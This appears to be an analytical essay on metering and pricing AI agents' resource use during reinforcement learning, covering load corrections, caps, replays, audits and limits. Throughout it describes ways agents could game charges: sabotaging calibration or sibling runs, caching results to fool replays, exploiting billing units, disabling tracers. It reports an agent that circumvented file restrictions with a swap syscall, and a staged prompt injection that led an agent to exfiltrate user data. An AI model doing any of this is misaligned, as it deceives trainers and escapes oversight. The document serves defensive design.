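Under the accounting principle of controllability, a company should judge managers only on results they control. Applied strictly to agents, the principle would rule out charging for elapsed time on a shared machine, because that time depends partly on other work the agent doesn't control.

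An economic result points to a different answer. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmstrom asked when an employer should base pay on some additional measurement. Let x be the result of the work, y the extra measurement and a the worker's effort. The employer should ignore y only if the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

The factor g doesn't depend on effort, so when the formula holds, anyone who already knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. If it doesn't hold, using y improves the contract, even if the worker has no control over y.

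A restaurant manager doesn't control the weather, but the owner can judge a poor day's takings better after learning that it rained. Similarly, knowing the load from other sandboxes helps the trainer work out how much of the elapsed time was due to the agent. If a fixed calibration program takes 45.2% longer than usual, a test that took 145 seconds would probably have taken about 100 on an idle machine, so the trainer can charge the agent for 100.

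The two ideas overlap, because this adjustment also removes something the agent couldn't control, but they differ over what the trainer should measure. Strict controllability would leave out elapsed time, so the agent would be charged nothing for waiting or for running slow programs. Holmstrom's result supports keeping elapsed time and measuring the load as well.

Other attempts at the same task also help show which costs were unavoidable. If every attempt uses 4 gigabytes, the task probably requires that much. GRPO uses this information when it subtracts the group's average reward. But the average doesn't show whether one attempt happened to run on a worse machine, or whether most attempts were wasteful and one was economical.

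Part of Holmstrom's argument doesn't apply to training. In his model, noise is expensive because workers dislike risk and want higher pay to accept it, but a language model in training isn't paid. Trainers still have other reasons to remove noise, because it makes learning slower and less reliable, and with standard GRPO it can produce large updates.

The adjustment also gives the agent a way to lower its charge. If the calibration program shares a machine with the agent, the agent can slow it down by starting heavy work, which makes the whole machine look busy. The trainer therefore has to measure only the load from other sandboxes. Several attempts at one task sharing a machine pose a similar risk, because an attempt that slows the others raises their charges and so improves its own relative score.

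### Judging a bill against a reference

A trainer can estimate what each task needs and judge the agent's charge against that estimate, as Ye and colleagues did with tool calls. Subtracting the estimate has no effect when training compares attempts at the same task, because every charge falls by the same amount. Dividing by the estimate does help, because a 4-gigabyte peak on a task that needs 4 gigabytes then incurs the same charge as a 0.2-gigabyte peak on a task that needs 0.2. But it also cuts the charge per gigabyte on the heavier task to a twentieth of that on the lighter one, so an agent could use the heavier task to hold memory for some other purpose at the lower rate.

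Lee and colleagues base the reference length on the model's own work. They give a bonus for correct maths answers that are short compared with 85% of the recent average length of correct answers. They raise the weight on this bonus slowly while accuracy holds, and cut it faster when accuracy drops by two points or more.

On a set of 500 maths problems, training cut their 1.7-billion-parameter model's token use by 62%, while accuracy went from 88.8% to 88.4%. On the hardest problems, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, so the model may have lost some reasoning that it needed. In a sandbox, this kind of reference also does not catch waste that is common. If most attempts leave a background job running, the average includes the job, and an attempt that does the same looks normal.

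### Free allowances

With a free allowance, the trainer charges only for use above a threshold. If the threshold were 450 seconds, Zheng and colleagues' three runs would all incur no charge, and the differences in time between them would not affect training. This works well against noise as long as nearly all honest attempts stay below the threshold.

A 400-second threshold would be slightly worse for the slow run than charging for every second. Only that run, at 402 seconds, would be charged, and only for two seconds, but standard GRPO would give it an advantage of −1.41 and the other two runs +0.71 each.

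Anything below the threshold is free, including a background job unrelated to the task. The main agent and its sub-agents must also share one allowance, or the agent could multiply the free amount by starting more sub-agents.

The trainer could also exempt tests, since they are the most obvious kind of prudent resource use. But an agent could then put plan B's exhaustive search into a file that the test program runs. It would be safer to exempt only the project's original tests, unchanged, and only for the first few runs.

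### Charging only successful attempts

When every attempt in a batch fails, λ cancels just as it does when every attempt succeeds. If the trainer charges for failures, training then pushes the model to fail in whatever way incurs the smallest charge. Charging only for successes removes that pressure and doesn't punish an agent for trying hard at a task that turned out to be too difficult.

Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest that it matters which answers a length penalty applies to. When they subtracted up to 0.3 for length from the score of every answer, right or wrong, accuracy on the 500 problems fell from 88.8% to 68.0% and the average length fell from 5,553 tokens to 561. When only correct answers could gain by being short, accuracy was 84.4% in one run but 59.6% in a second run from a different random start, so the change reduces the risk of a large drop in accuracy but does not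 remove it.

They also report that much smaller penalties on wrong answers caused collapse. Those results are hard to interpret because the published formula for those runs penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, the reverse of their explanation.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also recommend giving a secondary reward only when the main one reaches a set level. They found that a model often pursues the easier reward even if it carries less weight. Using fewer resources is usually easier than solving the task.

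However, penalizing only successes distorts the comparison between them. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) shows that failures, which have no length penalty, pull down the group's average penalty. If half the attempts succeed and each success has a penalty of 0.2, the average over the whole group is 0.1. Every success then looks 0.1 worse than average, although all successes have the same penalty. Comparing each success only with other successes would correct this.

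The main loophole is that failed attempts are not charged. A failed attempt that used the processor for an hour scores the same as one that stopped after a minute, so training does not favor the second. On tasks that the model rarely solves, most of the charges would disappear. The trainer can narrow the loophole by exempting failures only from charges for ordinary resources, and by charging every attempt for deleted data or harm to outside systems.

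### Caps

A cap limits the total charge, so a successful run can't score below a failed one just because it was very slow or the task was heavy. With a cap of 0.5, solving the 4-gigabyte task in the earlier example would score 0.5 instead of −0.2, and giving up would no longer score higher.

Once an agent reaches the cap, nothing else it does adds to its charge. At 0.002 per processor-minute, an agent reaches a cap of 0.5 after 250 minutes. The charge for Plan B's 300 minutes would be 0.5 instead of 0.6, and another thousand minutes would add nothing. An agent whose necessary work already reaches the cap could run any background job without further charge.

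With a separate cap on the charge for each resource, an agent that reached the cap for memory would still be charged for processor time. The trainer could also use a charge that keeps rising with use, but more and more slowly. The sandbox's own limits would still have to prevent extreme use.

### Measuring more than once

Averaging repeated measurements reduces noise from the machine. If the errors are independent, the average of five has about 45% of the random error of one. Li and colleagues' replay method can supply these measurements because it repeats the agent's commands without asking the model to solve the task again. However, each replay takes up a sandbox, which is expensive on a machine with reserved capacity.

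Replays don't remove the other false penalties. A heavy task needs as much memory the fifth time as the first, and an agent that carefully tests its work still takes longer than one that doesn't. Replays also can't safely repeat commands that affect real outside systems, since repeating a command that sends an email five times would send four extra emails.

An agent's program can appear to take less time in replays than it originally took. If it saves the result of a long calculation on an outside service, later replays can fetch the result instead of calculating it again. Four of the five measurements would then be short, and the median would miss the original work. Blocking the service during replays would prevent this, but it would also break programs that need the service for legitimate reasons. If the trainer instead bases the charge on the slowest measurement, the charge includes the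 original work, but also the delay from whichever run had the busiest machine.

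## Engineering effort and cheaper alternatives

Replays, load corrections and reference estimates would make charges fairer, but building them adds to the work of building the meters. The work has six parts, and the DSec platform that Huang and colleagues describe already covers some of it, because running millions of sandboxes requires many of the same tools.

| Part of the work | What DSec already has | What a trainer would have to add |
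|---|---|---|
| Collecting counts | Processor and memory limits, regular load readings from each machine | Network bytes, memory over time, graphics-processor time |
| Tying counts to episodes | An identifier for each sandbox, a separate process tree for each shell session | Tokens used by scripts and sub-agents, work done by shared services |
| Taking snapshots | Incremental disk snapshots, memory snapshots of microVMs | Comparisons between snapshots, copies that run without the agent |
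| Keeping measurements clean | Priority for sandboxes that are sensitive to delay | Reserved capacity or a correction for load |
| Setting prices | None described | Every price |
| Keeping up with changes | Separately versioned images, quality checks on new environments | Tests of the meters, reviews of the prices |

### Collecting counts and tying them to episodes

Reading the counters is probably the easiest part. TideSand, Li and colleagues' system for sharing machines, reads each sandbox's processor time and memory four times a second. At that rate, a machine with 3,200 containers would produce 12,800 readings a second. A program on the machine could add them up as they arrived and keep one total per episode. An installation that runs 3 million sandboxes a day would then store about 3 million records a day.

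Connecting events in a sandbox with the agent that caused them is harder. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with small programs loaded into the Linux kernel. It traces each new process back to the agent that started it. It also reads the agent's exchanges with the model before encryption and after decryption, then matches file names, addresses and commands in the model's replies with what the processes do shortly afterwards.

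They timed Claude Code on three jobs, running each three times with the tool and three times without. Tracing added 4.4 seconds (3.4%) to studying a code repository, 1.1 seconds (4.9%) to writing code and 0.3 seconds (0.4%) to compiling a repository, an average increase of 2.9%. An agent's time on the same task can vary by far more than this between runs, so the results suggest that tracing adds little time but don't show precisely how much.

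AgentSight records new programs, opened files and network connections, but a full bill would also need the number of bytes in every read and write. Counting them would mean handling many more events and could slow the agent more. Tracing is also less secure in a microVM, because the tracer would have to run inside the microVM, where an agent with full control could switch it off.

### Taking snapshots

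Existing tools can take a snapshot before and after each episode without adding much running time. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how long different systems take to save a sandbox's files and memory during software repair tasks. E2B's software took 1.07 seconds on average, and CubeSandbox took 0.84. Two one-second snapshots would add about 0.2% to the running time of DSec's median container.

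The stepwise baseline makes a comparison after every command, so the delays add up. Dong and colleagues replayed searches in which an agent repeatedly returned to earlier states to try something else. Saving and restoring states took 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox.

DeltaBox saves only what has changed. It freezes the layer that holds the sandbox's changed files and puts an empty layer on top. It also keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process, which shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. Each checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds, all while the agent is waiting for the model, and restoring one takes 1.86 milliseconds.

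Saving the files accounts for only 0.07 milliseconds of that work. On average, a step changed about 0.005% of the file data, which would be about 175 kilobytes in a 3.5-gigabyte file system. A trainer who only wanted a list of changed files after each step could probably get one with very little overhead.

DeltaBox can also start up to 64 copies of a sandbox in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each. That removes most of the work of creating copies for the stepwise baseline, but not the work of running them. Connecting DeltaBox to three existing agent systems took about 500, 800 and 2,200 lines of code.

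### What clean measurement costs

Crowding distorts charges for time, and DSec's machines are very crowded. One DSec installation has almost 160 machines, with about 30,000 processor cores in total, and runs up to 380,000 sandboxes at once. Huang and colleagues have seen a single machine run 3,200 containers, about 17 per core, without trouble.

This works because most agents are waiting for the model at any moment. If more than about one container in 17 needs a core at the same time, some have to wait. The platform could keep enough cores free for the busiest moments, but it would then lose the savings from packing containers so tightly.

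DSec doesn't reserve memory bandwidth for particular sandboxes, because Huang and colleagues consider the remaining slowdown tolerable. That slowdown may not be tolerable if charges are based on time.

Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that exclusive hardware would leave much of a machine's capacity unused. Their test machine had 56 cores and 112 gigabytes of memory for sandboxes. Each AlgoTune sandbox was entitled to 8 cores and 16 gigabytes, so only seven could run at a time under strict reservation. When another set of tasks, Terminal-Bench Science, ran under strict reservation, the machine used an average of 23% of its processor capacity.

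Across six combinations of model and task set, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per machine-hour as strict reservation, with similar timing accuracy. Strict reservation would therefore need 3.8 to 10 times as many machine-hours for the same work. If sandboxes made up a fifth of a training run's cost on shared machines, that increase would raise the total cost by 56% to 180%.

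To decide when to release a tool call, TideSand predicts the call's processor use from the peaks of the sandbox's last three calls. Among AlgoTune calls that lasted at least a second in five reference runs, 93% to 96%, depending on the settings, took less than 10% longer than the slowest of those runs. The other 4% to 7% could still lead to false penalties. The software that manages the sandboxes is also large, at about 21,000 lines of code, although the scheduling policy takes up only 1,500 of them.

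A trainer could instead replay a sample of episodes on reserved hardware. If 1% of episodes were replayed at ten times the usual machine time, total machine time would rise by 10%. The replays would show how much crowding distorts charges on average, but they wouldn't correct the bills of the other 99%.

### Setting the prices

Deleted files and changed security settings have no market price, and even resources that do are hard to measure on one scale. An hour of one processor costs as much as holding a gibibyte of memory for 3.1 hours at E2B's rates, or about 6 hours at Vercel's. Both ratios may underprice memory for DSec, where it is scarcer than processor time.

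Economists have long recommended taxing pollution at the value of the damage that one more unit causes. In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (1971), Baumol and Oates observed that this had rarely proved feasible. They proposed choosing an acceptable level of pollution and adjusting the tax until polluters meet it. A trainer could likewise set a target, such as an average of 20 processor-minutes per solved task, and raise the price of processor time as long as agents exceed it. Choosing a target is probably easier than estimating what a minute of processor time is worth.

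This becomes harder with eight metered items. A higher price for processor time may lead agents to use more memory, which then needs a higher price too. Raising every price by the same proportion has no effect under standard GRPO when all attempts succeed, so the trainer might never reach the targets.

Suitable prices also vary between tasks. During one week, DSec's containers used 102,171 different workspaces, each containing a task's code and the software it needs. At five minutes each, writing a price list for every workspace would take about 8,500 hours. The trainer could use one list for a whole class of tasks, or have a model write the lists, but either way some prices would be wrong.

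An agent can also learn during training to exploit the units it is charged for. If the price is per file, it can pack 4,000 files into one archive. If the price is per request, it can combine many requests into one, and if the price is per process, it can run many threads inside a single process. All of these lower the bill without necessarily reducing the work or the harm.

The trainer has to update the meters and prices as the environments change. DSec's sandboxes used 103 toolkits during the same week. Updating one toolkit could change how much memory thousands of tasks need, making their reference estimates out of date.

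Agents can also find new ways around the controls. After Huang and colleagues restricted access to certain files, one agent tried to reach protected contents with a system call that swaps the data of two files. The attempt corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. A team that relied on meters would need to keep looking for similar workarounds.

### When a limit beats a price

In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a regulator who is unsure of a polluter's costs should set a price rather than a fixed quantity. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) restates his rule that a price is better when the marginal benefit of control changes more slowly than its marginal cost, and a quantity is better when it changes faster.

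For an agent, let b be how quickly the harm from an extra unit of a resource rises with use, and c how quickly the value of an extra unit falls. The trainer doesn't know the exact value of an extra unit on each task, and σ² is the variance of that uncertainty. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the average advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is

Δ = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

A price is better when Δ is positive, so when c is larger than b.

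Suppose light and heavy tasks are equally common, and the trainer can't tell them apart. When an agent is using q gigabytes of memory, a little more is worth 7 − q per gigabyte on a light task and 11 − q on a heavy one. The trainer can either charge 6 per gigabyte or limit every agent to 3 gigabytes. With the charge, the agent uses 1 gigabyte on light tasks and 5 on heavy ones. With the limit, it uses 3 on both.

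| Harm from an extra gigabyte | Best use, light task | Best use, heavy task | Average loss with the price | Average loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 | 1 GB | 5 GB | 0 | 2 |
| Zero up to 1 GB, then rising by 3 per gigabyte | 2.5 GB | 3.5 GB | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Tokens resemble the first row, because the millionth token costs about as much to produce as the first. Memory on a crowded machine is closer to the second row, because using the last few gigabytes can make other agents' programs fail. This is a good reason to charge for tokens and limit memory.

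The comparison is less exact for real agents. Weitzman's regulator sets the quantity itself, while a sandbox limit only sets a maximum, which weakens the case for limits. But his polluter responds to the actual price the regulator sets, while standard GRPO can make a small price act like a large one, which strengthens the case for limits.

A trainer could also set a single limit on the total bill, so that an agent that used fewer tokens could use more memory. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* studies a similar arrangement in which polluters can trade permits for different goods. It finds that separate fixed limits can work better when the goods aren't perfect substitutes. If the benefits of limiting each good are independent, tradable limits are never the best choice. Saving tokens doesn't make an overloaded machine less likely to fail, so memory should probably have its own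 limit.

### Limits and blocks

Setting limits on DSec takes little extra work because users already specify processor, memory and time limits when they request a sandbox. Choosing the values is harder. Zheng and colleagues, who built AgentCgroup, found that agents need their peak memory less than 2% of the time. They estimate that a limit set at the peak wastes over 90% of the reserved memory, while a limit set at the average would kill programs during normal bursts of work.

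Slowing programs down can avoid some of those failures. In one experiment, three replayed runs together needed about 1,233 megabytes on a system with 1,100 available. With no slowdown, the system killed one of the three. When it slowed the two low-priority runs, all three finished, and the high-priority run took only 2.8% longer. A charge for elapsed time would have to exclude the delay to the low-priority runs.

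Blocking access to a resource removes the need to price it. DSec's network rules already block access, and its file rules apply even to agents running as root. But under a complete network ban, every attempt at the nine SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests need the internet would fail.

### Charging more for undeclared use

Another option is to charge a high default rate for anything the agent doesn't declare in advance. In AgentCgroup, an agent can already declare before running a command whether it expects to need a lot of memory or a little, and the system sets a soft limit based on that. If the system has to kill the command, it tells the agent how much memory the command used so that the agent can try a smaller job. Zheng and colleagues tested their controls on recorded runs, so the results don't show whether models can declare their needs accurately.

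If declarations were free, an agent would do best to declare as much as possible. Suppose instead that it pays the normal price for everything it declares, used or not, and k times that price for anything above the declaration. Its average bill is lowest when the chance of exceeding the declaration is 1/k. If k is 10, the agent should declare an amount it expects to exceed one time in ten.

An agent that discovers halfway through a task that it needs a large calculation would still pay the high rate, unless it could revise its declaration. The default rate can cover unforeseen things, such as a connection to an unfamiliar address, but only if a meter records them. The default rate therefore reduces the work of setting prices but saves very little work on measurement.

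### Auditing a sample

Detailed audits can uncover behaviour that nobody thought to price. In one AgentSight test, a web page contained hidden instructions that led a coding agent to send a file of user account details to an outside server. The tool condensed 521 events into 37, and a second model used that record to flag the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. This was a single staged attack, so it doesn't show how often the second model would miss a real attack or wrongly flag an agent.

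If a behaviour occurs in 1% of episodes, 300 random audits have a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it occurs once in 10,000 episodes, you need about 30,000 audits for the same chance, equal to 1% of DSec's daily sandboxes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that AgentSight's second model adds delay and expense, but don't say how much.

Audits are more useful for finding gaps than for setting charges. Most violations would go uncharged, and under standard GRPO, a huge charge in the audited episodes wouldn't make up for that. But once an audit finds a gap, the trainer can close it with a meter, a limit or a block.

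The table compares these options. Entries marked "measured" come from a published test or count, and those marked "judgement" are estimates based on the arguments above.

| Approach | Coverage | False penalties | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full metering | Widest, but misses unused access and later effects (judgement) | With TideSand, 4–7% of AlgoTune calls ran at least 10% slow (measured) | Tracing added 2.9% to running time, and strict reservation needed 3.8–10 times the machine-hours (measured); prices need constant work (judgement) |
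| Hard limits | Extreme use only (judgement) | One of three replayed runs killed when memory was short (measured) | Low where the platform already supports them (judgement) |
| Blocked access | Complete for the blocked route, if the block holds (judgement) | Nine of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks need the internet for their tests (measured) | Low at first, then regular repairs (judgement) |
| High default for undeclared use | Whatever the meters record (judgement) | High when needs are hard to predict (judgement) | Almost as much as full metering, with fewer prices to set (judgement) |
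| Audits of a sample | Broad, but misses rare behaviour (judgement) | Few, if audits don't set charges (judgement) | Tracing added 2.9% to running time (measured); moderate overall (judgement) |
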